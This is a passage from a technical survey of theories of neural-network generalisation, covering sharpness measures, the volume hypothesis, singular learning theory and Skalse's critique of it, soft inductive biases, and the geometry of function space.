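The right measure of sharpness also depends on the data. Andriushchenko and colleagues study a linear model whose coefficients are products of two weights, with uncorrelated inputs of equal variance. With suitable scaling, the average rise in loss under small random changes to the weights is proportional to the sum of the absolute coefficients, and the worst-case rise is proportional to the largest absolute coefficient. For the coefficients (1, 0, 0, 0), the sum and the maximum are both 1, and for (½, ½, ½,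 ½) they are 2 and ½. The first function is therefore flatter by average sharpness, and the second by worst-case sharpness. The first is a better guess if only a few inputs matter, and the second if they all do.

The newest study, *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), is more favourable. It paired each measure of sharpness with a measure of complexity. For every pair of networks in which one was lower on both measures, the researchers counted how often that network still had the larger gap between test and training loss. Chance would give a rate of 50%.

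For a ResNet-18 without batch normalisation, the rate was 49.5% using the trace of the adaptive Hessian and the size of the weights. Replacing the trace with the average rise in loss after changing every weight at random by about half its own size reduced the rate to 3.4%. Changes that large cover a much wider region than the Hessian describes, so this improvement is not evidence that zero eigenvalues predict generalisation.

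The most reliable measure of complexity was the overall size of the network's outputs. In a pool of networks with different architectures and optimisers, pairing it with the wider measure of sharpness gave a rate of 6.6%, compared with 27% for the size of the weights. This may be partly mechanical, because when the training loss is near zero, the gap between training and test loss is mostly test loss, and larger outputs increase the loss from each mistake without changing the number of mistakes. Even this pair failed for one network, a WideResNet without batch normalisation, where the rate was 31%.

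*Rényi Sharpness* (2025) reports that its measure correlates more strongly with generalisation than other sharpness measures do on several tasks. However, the measure has an adjustable parameter, and the paper plots results for the value that gave the highest correlation, which makes a strong result easier to obtain.

Training for flatness can improve generalisation even if flatness predicts it poorly. Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which reduces the highest loss in a small neighbourhood of the weights, often improves accuracy. Cheng and colleagues compare SAM to weight decay, which also often helps even though rescaling can change the size of a network's weights without affecting its predictions.

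### The volume hypothesis

Chiang and colleagues proposed in 2022 that minima that generalise well occupy more of the weight space than minima that generalise badly. On this view, almost any method that fits the training data will tend to find weights that generalise, and gradient descent has no special role. Measuring a region's volume by the probability that random starting weights fall in it avoids the problem of infinite volumes described above.

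The most direct test, called guess and check, draws random weights until a network classifies every training example correctly, then measures that network's accuracy on new data. Chiang and colleagues found that such networks generalised about as well as trained ones.

In *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, Peleg and Hein (2024) traced this result to SGD's starting weights. They fitted 2,000 small convolutional networks to 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With starting weights between −1 and 1, as in the original experiment, SGD reached 83.6% accuracy on new images and guess and check reached 82.8%. Weights this large produce large outputs, so the gradient almost vanishes as soon as the network fits the data, and SGD effectively stops early. With standard starting weights, SGD reached 96.3%. Guess and check did not improve, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network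 without biases does not change its classifications.

Peleg and Hein also ran SGD from networks found by guess and check, which already fitted the training data. This improved nearly all of them on new images. Wider networks generalised better when trained with SGD, but not when found by guess and check. Extra depth worsened generalisation with guess and check and did not improve it with SGD. In these experiments, the best solutions therefore occupied only a small part of the region of weight space that fits the training data.

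This evidence is limited to very small data sets because guessing takes too many tries on larger ones. A function that guesses between two classes at random fits 32 examples about once in 4 billion tries. Other methods explore the weight space more efficiently, and their results support the hypothesis. *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network* (2022) found that typical networks that fit the data had much higher test accuracy than trained ones. Yang and colleagues reported in 2026 that typical solutions in many models did at least as well as those from carefully tuned SGD. In one of their examples, the advantage disappeared in wide networks.

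Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suggest that the results disagree because the data sets differ in size. They studied networks in which every weight is 1 or −1, and estimated how many weight settings produce each combination of training and test accuracy. Their algorithm flips a few weights at a time and avoids combinations it has already visited often. The estimate comes from how much avoidance is needed to visit all the combinations equally. The table gives results for their basic network, which has 75,958 weights.

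| Images | Training examples | Accuracy of a typical network that fits | Gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 56.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 69.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 75.7% |

As Pakman and colleagues emphasise, the difference in accuracy shrinks as the data set grows. The ratio of error rates has no consistent trend. With 30 MNIST examples, the typical network made 1.7 times as many errors as gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many. On Fashion-MNIST, the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4. It is therefore uncertain whether typical networks would catch up on much larger data sets. It is also uncertain whether the same trend holds for ordinary weights, which can take any value.

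Architecture also matters. In *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?*, Alexander, Ran-Milo and colleagues (2025) study the recovery of a low-rank matrix from incomplete measurements. They prove that as the network gets wider, guess and check becomes no better than drawing weights at random and ignoring the training data. They also prove that for linear networks with normalised Gaussian weights, guess and check's generalisation becomes perfect as depth increases. Gradient descent from small starting weights did well in all their experiments.

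The earlier 2 × 2 matrix with one unknown entry suggests why. In a wide linear network, each entry of the overall matrix is a sum over many hidden units. With random weights the entries become almost independent, so knowing three of them reveals almost nothing about the fourth. In a deep network, the product of many random matrices is usually close to rank one, so if the three known entries are equal, the fourth is usually nearly equal to them.

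### How more data changes which minima are large

Neither hypothesis explains why networks generalise better when they have more training data. To investigate this, Fan and colleagues trained networks on data sets of different sizes and compared them all on the same small data set. A network trained on all 60,000 MNIST images also fits any 60 of them, so it is close to a minimum of the loss on those 60 images, but training on those 60 alone never reaches that minimum.

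They estimated the volume of the low-loss region around each network by moving its weights in 500 random directions until the loss reached a threshold, usually 0.1. If r is the distance travelled in one direction and n is the number of weights, the volume is proportional to the average of rⁿ. Their MNIST network has about 235,000 weights, so increasing every distance by only 1% multiplies the volume by about 10¹⁰¹⁶.

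This method measures only the region that straight lines from the network's weights can reach, so the volume stays finite. Fan and colleagues calculate that in the abx network the region's area is the same at every point on ab = 1, because replacing (a, b) with (ca, b/c) keeps straight lines straight and preserves area. In larger networks, multiplying one layer by c and dividing the next by c preserves volume only if both layers have the same number of weights, so they scaled each random change to the size of the weights in its layer or filter.

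Fan and colleagues compared networks trained on different amounts of data from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and two other image data sets. On the small data sets, the networks trained on little data had the largest volumes and the worst accuracy on new images. Those trained on more data were sharper on the same examples but generalised far better. This result contradicts the flat-minima hypothesis. It agrees with the volume hypothesis because training found the larger minima.

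Adding data almost always shrank the minima's volumes. The minima found with little data shrank fastest, and often vanished because their loss on the new examples was above the threshold. Minima that had been relatively small then became the largest left. In this account, more data improves generalisation by removing large regions of bad solutions, rather than leading training to flatter minima.

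For image data, the largest distance r was roughly proportional to a power of the number of examples.

| Network | Accuracy with 0.1% of the data | Accuracy with all the data | Exponent | Implied fall in r for 1,000 times more data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 67.5% | 97.7% | −0.18 | 3.6 times |
| MNIST, convolutional | 70.5% | 99.1% | −0.09 | 1.8 times |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected | 19.7% | 52.8% | −0.34 | 10 times |
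| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 23.0% | 75.5% | −0.23 | 5 times |

The exponents depend on the method. Lowering the loss threshold to 0.01 changes the first exponent from −0.18 to −0.26, although the order of the volumes stays the same. The comparison may also favour networks trained on little data, because a network that has to fit only 60 images can reach a very low loss, which leaves it further below the threshold.

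Sharp minima can generalise poorly. When Fan and colleagues added wrongly labelled images to the training data, the resulting minima usually had much smaller volumes and generalised worse. As little as 3% of such images noticeably affected volume. With the training data fixed, SAM and smaller batches both gave larger volumes and better accuracy, in line with the older findings. Flatness may therefore help to compare networks trained on the same data, even though it fails across data sets of different sizes.

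The pattern for images did not hold for two other tasks, classifying points on a spiral and addition modulo 97. In these tasks, training with less data sometimes found minima with smaller volumes than those found with more data. Fan and colleagues suggest that small minima could be so numerous that their total volume is large. This is possible, but it means measuring individual minima cannot refute the volume hypothesis.

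The addition task also showed grokking. Between 500 and 5,000 passes through the data, training loss hardly changed, accuracy on new sums rose sharply and the volume shrank steadily. In the grokking experiments described earlier, by contrast, the estimated learning coefficient fell. The two findings are compatible, because the learning coefficient does not measure the volume at a fixed loss. Fan and colleagues cite other work in which the network's description length also fell during grokking, so its final solution could be simple without being flat.

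## Whether degeneracy helps or hinders an explanation of generalisation

Flatness does not reliably predict which networks generalise, but degeneracy could help explain generalisation in another way. If simple functions correspond to more weight settings than complex ones, a network that fits its data will probably compute a simple function. Critics reply that degeneracy alone is not enough, because models that generalise badly also have redundant weights. An explanation therefore needs something specific to neural networks, their data or their training.

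### How redundancy could favour simple functions

Computers store weights with finite precision, so a network has a finite number of possible settings. The forum post *My impression of singular learning theory* measures a function's complexity by the share of settings that compute it, with a smaller share meaning greater complexity. A simple function has a larger share because the weights it doesn't need can vary, while a complex function needs most weights to have particular values. If training were equally likely to end at any of the settings that fit the data equally well, its chance of finding each function would be proportional to that function's share.

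The 26-weight linear network of Muta and Imaizumi, with three inputs, two hidden units and ten outputs, fits this description. Setting the six input weights to zero is enough to compute the zero function, so this takes six conditions and leaves the 20 output weights free. A function of rank one takes 14 conditions. Four make each unit's input weights proportional to a fixed vector, and ten give the outputs the right sizes. A function of rank two takes 22. The learning coefficient λ is half the number of conditions, so it is 3, 7 and 11 for ranks zero, one and two. A regular model with 26 weights would have λ = 13.

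Levine (2026) gives a Bayesian argument in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians. The posterior concentrates where λ is small, and the expected error, λ/n, is also lower there, so a "simple" network is one with a small λ, however many weights it has.

### Why critics look elsewhere

One of several criticisms of this account is that training converges easily to good and bad solutions alike. Levine recalls a 2016 experiment in which large networks reached zero training error on random labels. A two-layer network with 2n + d weights can fit any labels on n points with d inputs each. For the 60,000 images in MNIST, that is 120,784 weights. Cooper's smooth manifold of minima exists for almost all targets, and the rank condition for fast convergence does not involve the targets. Both results also apply to random labels, so neither can explain why networks trained on real labels generalise.

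Another objection is that much of the degeneracy consists of different weights that compute the same function. Commenters on *My impression of singular learning theory* discussed the network abx with target 0, whose minima are the lines a = 0 and b = 0. The posterior concentrates where the lines cross, but every point on them computes the zero function, so the post's author asked why anyone interested in generalisation would need to know which point training reaches.

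One answer was that training stops before it reaches an exact minimum. Within a distance of 0.1 from (0, 1), the product ab can be about 0.1, but within the same distance of the origin it is at most 0.005, so incomplete training matters less near the most degenerate point. Another commenter pointed out that the idea of a bias towards simple functions goes back to the 1990s. In this commenter's view, singular learning theory adds the attraction to the most singular points, but there was no apparent mechanism by which stochastic gradient descent would share it. Larsson agrees that there is little prior reason to expect gradient methods to prefer singular solutions, but sees growing empirical evidence that they do.

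### Skalse's argument and its polynomial

The best-known criticism is Joar Skalse's *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory* (2023). It starts from the puzzle that a network with 500,000 weights generalises well from 50,000 MNIST images, while a polynomial of degree 500,000 fitted to 50,000 points should generalise badly. Redundant weights do not remove the puzzle, because a network can often fit the true training labels and randomised test labels together. The network can therefore represent functions that fit the training data and fail on everything else.

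His argument has three premises:

1. To understand how a learning method generalises, we must understand its inductive bias, meaning which of the functions that fit the data it prefers.
2. A Bayesian learner's inductive bias depends on its prior over the weights and on its parameter–function map, which takes each setting of the weights to the function it computes.
3. Singular learning theory abstracts away from both.

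Skalse concludes that the theory cannot explain generalisation. The first premise applies when data are limited. With unlimited data, classical theory already guarantees that many methods generalise, whatever their bias, and he thinks results about that limit are of little interest.

To illustrate the third premise, he describes a model with 15 weights that computes polynomials of degree four. Each coefficient is a product of a different number of weights. The comments imply that the constant term was originally a single weight and the coefficient of x⁴ a product of five. When a reader objected that this favours the constant function, Skalse replied that he had put the parameters the wrong way around, and corrected the post. The intended model is therefore presumably

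f(x) = θ₁θ₂θ₃θ₄θ₅ + θ₆θ₇θ₈θ₉x + θ₁₀θ₁₁θ₁₂x² + θ₁₃θ₁₄x³ + θ₁₅x⁴.

The constant function 1 and x⁴ both fit the only training example, x = 1 with target 1. Skalse argues that x⁴ has the lower λ, because more directions in weight space leave it unchanged. The model would then tend to learn x⁴, the less plausible function.

Calculating λ does not confirm this. On the single training example, λ is ½ at every perfect fit, because changing θ₁₅ always changes the output to first order. To compare the two functions, we need the population loss with each of them in turn as the true function. If the inputs take at least five different values, this loss has the same λ as the sum of the squared errors in the five coefficients. Each coefficient has its own weights, so we can calculate its contribution to λ separately and add the results. A product of weights contributes ½ whether or not its target is zero,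 so λ is 5/2 for both functions and for every other polynomial the model can compute.

| | f(x) = 1 | f(x) = x⁴ |
|---|---|---|
| Largest number of zero Hessian eigenvalues | 13 | 14 |
| Dimension of the set of weights that compute f | 10 | 10 |
| λ | 5/2 | 5/2 |
| Largest multiplicity m | 7 | 11 |

The first row may explain Skalse's intuition. With θ₁₅ = 1 and every other weight zero, changing any one of the other 14 weights leaves the function x⁴ unchanged. But changing several together alters it, so these 14 directions do not form a flat set.

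x⁴ does have an advantage over the constant function, but only through the multiplicity, which has a much weaker effect than λ. If each weight is uniformly distributed between −2 and 2, all five coefficients are within 0.01 of those of x⁴ about 50 times as often as they are within 0.01 of those of the constant function. Tightening the tolerance to 0.0001 raises this ratio fivefold, to about 250. A difference of ½ in λ would have raised it by a factor of 100.

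Skalse's general point does not depend on this example. Daniel Murfet, a mathematician who applies singular learning theory to neural networks, granted in the comments that someone could build a model in which the simpler function has the higher λ. One weight is enough:

f(x) = u² + (1 − u²)x⁴.

Every value of u fits the training example. If the true function is x⁴, the loss near u = 0 is proportional to u⁴ and λ is ¼. If the true function is 1, the loss near u = 1 is quadratic and λ is ½. When u is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the model is 20 times as likely to be within 0.01 of x⁴ as within 0.01 of the constant function. With a tolerance of 0.0001, it is 200 times as likely.

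Murfet did not regard this as a contradiction, because λ measures the information needed to refine weights that are already almost right, not the length of the shortest program for the function. The amount of information needed depends on the model.

Another commenter called the polynomial pathological because its symmetries are the same everywhere, and argued that in neural networks, simpler functions have additional symmetries. A ReLU network with one input computes a line with bends. If two neighbouring pieces line up, the bend between them disappears, and its position can vary without changing the function. Similarly, in the 26-weight linear network, zeroing a unit's three input weights lets its ten output weights vary without changing the function, so λ falls with the rank. In the polynomial, no weight affects more than one coefficient, so λ is always the same. Skalse accepted that simplicity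 and low λ probably go together in neural networks, but replied that this is a fact about how networks represent functions and does not follow from the general theory.

### What the two sides agreed on

Foré, a professor at the University of Amsterdam, disputed the third premise. The definition of λ involves the true distribution, the prior and the parameter–function map, so the theory does take the map into account. He also pointed out that the λ/n formula describes generalisation, though only for Bayesian learning with a lot of data.

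Foré is right about what λ depends on. But the λ/n formula holds for every map that meets the theory's conditions, including maps poorly suited to real problems, so the formula alone is not enough to identify the good ones. That requires calculating or estimating λ for a particular network and kind of data. The prior matters less, because every smooth prior that is positive at the best weights gives the same λ.

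Murfet separated two questions that people often confuse. The first is how overparameterised models can generalise at all, when classical model selection penalises every extra parameter. He thought singular learning theory came close to answering this, apart from doubts about the large-data limit, the difference between Bayesian learning and gradient descent, and some technical conditions. The second is why neural networks in particular generalise well on the data people actually use. He said the theory does not answer this, because any answer must involve something specific to neural networks, and the available results covered only a few simple kinds of network.

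Skalse agreed that this was his criticism, and added that the first question is not very mysterious to a Bayesian. Murfet accepted that some expository posts had led readers to believe the theory had settled the second question. Both expected the theory to be useful for studying sudden changes during training.

They still disagreed about where to look for an answer. Murfet pointed out that the theory reduces the second question to a more definite one. For a single network drawn from the posterior, the expected error is approximately

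L₀ + (λ + ν)/n,

where L₀ is roughly the loss at the best weights and ν, the singular fluctuation, is a second number that depends on the model and the data. The question is then why neural networks have low values of L₀, λ and ν on natural data. Skalse called this reduction relevant and non-trivial, but thought that studying the parameter–function map directly would get closer to a solution.

Levine proposes a test of whether a small λ accompanies a mechanism that people can understand. A network with one hidden layer and a quadratic activation learns to add two numbers modulo p. In some perfect solutions, each hidden unit's weights follow a sine wave of a single frequency, much as researchers have found in trained networks. The open problem is whether, in a ball around such a solution, every perfect fit with the smallest λ has this form. The first interesting case has p = 5 and nine hidden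 units. A counterexample would show that low λ and an understandable mechanism need not occur together in a neural network, just as low λ and simplicity need not occur together in the one-weight polynomial.

Other critics doubt that the large-data limit is a good approximation for finite data. *SLT is a thermodynamic theory of Bayesian learning* accepts Watanabe's results but warns that, with finite data, the approximation error may grow exponentially with the number of weights. *Learning zero, and what SLT gets wrong about it* makes a similar case using a two-layer network that learns the zero function. One reply to Skalse treats the accuracy of the limit as an empirical question and cites a small model in which the free-energy formula worked well with relatively little data.

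### The parameter–function map

Skalse's own explanation combines two claims. First, a network with randomly drawn weights computes a function f with probability roughly 2^(−K(f)), where K(f) is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that computes it. Second, stochastic gradient descent behaves roughly like drawing weights at random until they fit the training data. He focuses on the map from weights to functions mainly because changing the architecture often affects generalisation a lot, while changing the optimiser usually has little effect.

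The physicist Ard Louis also contrasts neural networks with polynomial fits. For data without noise, Louis (2025) assigns a likelihood of 1 to functions that fit every example and 0 to all others. The data can then rule out functions but cannot change the odds between two that both fit, so those odds depend only on the initial bias of the map from parameters to functions.

Half of Skalse's first claim holds for any simple map. Suppose a function occupies a share p of the weight space. Given the map, a code can identify the function in about log₂(1/p) bits, so its shortest program has at most about that many bits plus a constant c for describing the map:

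K(f) ≤ log₂(1/p) + c, and therefore p ≤ 2^(c − K(f)).

A function that needs 100 bits more than c can therefore occupy at most 2⁻¹⁰⁰ of the weight space, or about 10⁻³⁰.

A commenter on Skalse's post used a version of this argument against him. The bound applies to polynomial models too, and it is only an upper limit, so it prevents complex functions from having large shares without guaranteeing large shares for simple ones. In Skalse's own polynomial, the constant function has a smaller share than x⁴, which the bound allows. The bound therefore leaves unexplained why so many useful simple functions have adequate shares in neural networks. Skalse's account has the same gap he found in singular learning theory, although experiments on random networks partly fill it by measuring the shares.

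His second claim has also weakened since 2023. Peleg and Hein found that stochastic gradient descent generalised much better than random sampling when it started from standard weights, and that extra width improved only the trained networks. If training improves on random sampling, the map's shares cannot fully explain generalisation.

### A preference without degenerate minima

Andrew Gordon Wilson argues in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* that neural networks are not the only models that can generalise with more parameters than data. He attributes this ability to a soft inductive bias, meaning that a model can represent almost anything but is biased towards simple solutions when several fit. His main example is a polynomial with a penalty Σγʲwⱼ² on its coefficients wⱼ, where γ is greater than 1, so that higher powers are penalised more heavily. A polynomial of order 150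 with this kind of penalty fits simple data sensibly and can also fit pure noise.

The penalty changes which polynomials are preferred in Skalse's training example. The five coefficients must add up to 1 to fit the point (1, 1). Without the penalty, the loss is flat over this four-dimensional set of perfect fits, so it does not determine which one training selects. The penalised loss is strictly convex and so has one nondegenerate minimum. With γ = 10 and a very weak penalty, this minimum has a constant term of 0.90 and an x⁴ coefficient of 0.00009. Degenerate minima are therefore not necessary for an overparameterised model to generalise.

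Wilson describes the benefit of simplicity with a bound that has nothing to do with curvature. Give every function h a prior probability P(h) before seeing the data. For errors between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ,

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ))/(2n)).

If P(h) = 2^(−L), where L is the length in bits of a compressed description of the function, a network with a short description and a low training error must generalise. Wilson cites a related bound that, with 95% confidence, limits the error of a CIFAR-10 classifier with millions of weights to at most 16.6%. For the formula above to give the same figure with 50,000 examples and no training errors, the description could be at most about 4,000 bits long.

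In this account, degeneracy helps indirectly, because flat directions allow shorter descriptions. Wilson also argues that adding parameters greatly increases the volume of flat solutions, which makes them easier to find. He measures flatness by effective dimensionality, the sum of h/(h + α) over the Hessian eigenvalues h, for some constant α. This measure has the scale problem described earlier. With α = 1, the abx network has an effective dimensionality of 0.67 at (1, 1) and 0.99 at (10, 0.1), although it computes the same function at both points. Wilson acknowledges the problem but maintains that the link between flatness and generalisation is real.

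He also emphasises that the low-loss paths between separately trained networks pass through different functions, which make different predictions on test data. Connected minima can therefore differ in how well they generalise, and their connectedness does not determine which one training reaches.

Wilson also concludes that good generalisation does not require the biases of stochastic optimisers, citing the original guess-and-check experiments. Peleg and Hein's later results weaken that evidence but do not affect the bound, which applies regardless of how training produced the function.

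### The role of data and training

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, propose a research programme called learning mechanics, which would predict the course of training from first principles. They accept as important the common explanations that the large number of weights makes optimisation easy and that an implicit bias leads training to simple functions. But they argue that neither explanation is complete until someone shows how training produces these effects. They expect the full explanation to depend on specific properties of neural networks and natural data, and list as an open problem whether networks minimise any precise measure of a function's complexity.

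How gradient descent limits curvature is well understood, but how this affects generalisation is not. When a typical network trains by gradient descent on all its data at once, the largest Hessian eigenvalue rises until it is near 2/η, the convergence limit for step size η, and stays there. Halving the step size therefore roughly doubles the final eigenvalue. Above the limit, the weights oscillate along the sharpest direction, and third-order terms in the loss turn the oscillations into movement towards lower curvature. Simon and colleagues report that gradient flow with a curvature penalty closely models the whole training path. Why this penalty sometimes improves generalisation remains an open question.

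They also describe evidence that the details of the parameter–function map matter less than Skalse suggests. Convolutional networks and transformers perform similarly on images when their training is matched. Image generators built on these two architectures even produced nearly identical pictures from the same random noise. In Skalse's examples, however, fully connected and convolutional networks generalise differently. Both views could be right if the successful architectures share a bias that suits natural data and fully connected networks lack part of it.

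Some researchers who use singular learning theory also emphasise data. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that patterns in the data shape a network's internal structure, which affects how it generalises. This is consistent with λ depending on the data.

The training data may not contain enough information to determine which rule was intended. Levine discusses an agent trained in a video game to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. It learned to move right, and ignored the coin when the coin was somewhere else. Moving right and going to the coin both fit the training data perfectly. The theory gives a reason for a Bayesian learner to choose the rule with the lower λ, but no reason to expect that rule to be the intended one. Levine notes that in a simplified version of the game, the input encoding determines which rule a linear model learns. The question is open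 for neural networks of finite width, even those with two hidden units.

### Function space has singular points too

If many weight settings compute the same function, one could ignore the weights and study only the set of functions that the network can express. Researchers in neuroalgebraic geometry, which applies algebraic geometry to neural networks, call this set the neuromanifold. Each function appears in it only once, so the redundancy disappears. However, the neuromanifold can still have singular points, such as cusps and places where it crosses itself.

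*Algebra Unveils Deep Learning* (2025) explains how these points can attract training. For example, a model with one weight t and output t²x₁ + t³x₂ has outputs (t², t³) on the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1). As t varies, these outputs trace a curve with a cusp at the origin. Minimising the squared error means finding the point on the curve closest to the targets. For the targets (−1, 1), that point is the cusp, where the model computes the zero function. This also holds for any targets (−p, q) with p > 0 and q² ≤ 2p, so a whole region of targets leads to the same function. A smooth point of the curve can be the closest point only for targets on a single line.

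The singular points are often functions that a smaller network could compute, so this attraction could produce a bias towards simplicity. *Geometry of Lightning Self-Attention* (2024) proves that in a single layer of attention without the softmax, the singular points occur exactly where both of the layer's matrices have rank at most one. The paper suggests that this may explain a bias towards very low rank.

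But not every singular point attracts training. *On the Geometry and Optimization of Polynomial Convolutional Networks* (2024) finds that the singular points in its networks also come from smaller networks, but proves that, of these points, only the zero function is a critical point of the distance to the target. The attraction is even weaker in a linear network with two inputs, one hidden unit and two outputs. This network can express every 2 × 2 matrix of rank at most one, and the only singular point is the zero matrix. The closest such matrix to a nonzero target keeps the target's largest singular value, so the zero matrix is closest only when the target is zero.

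With a second hidden unit, the network can express every 2 × 2 matrix, so its function space has no singular points. But parameterising the matrix by the network's weights still affects training. In the earlier example with singular values 2 and 1, the network had half learned the first mode at time 3.6 and the second at time 6.9. If we apply gradient flow directly to the four entries of the matrix, starting from zero, both modes are half learned at time 0.69.

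Training a network's weights instead of the matrix entries directly can also change the final prediction. In the earlier example, where three entries are known to be 1 and the fourth is unknown, the two-layer network predicts a value close to 1 for the unknown entry if it starts from very small weights. Gradient flow on the entries leaves the unknown entry at its starting value of 0, because that entry receives no gradient. Both methods can express the same functions and use the same data and loss, so a theory that considers only the set of functions cannot explain why their predictions differ.
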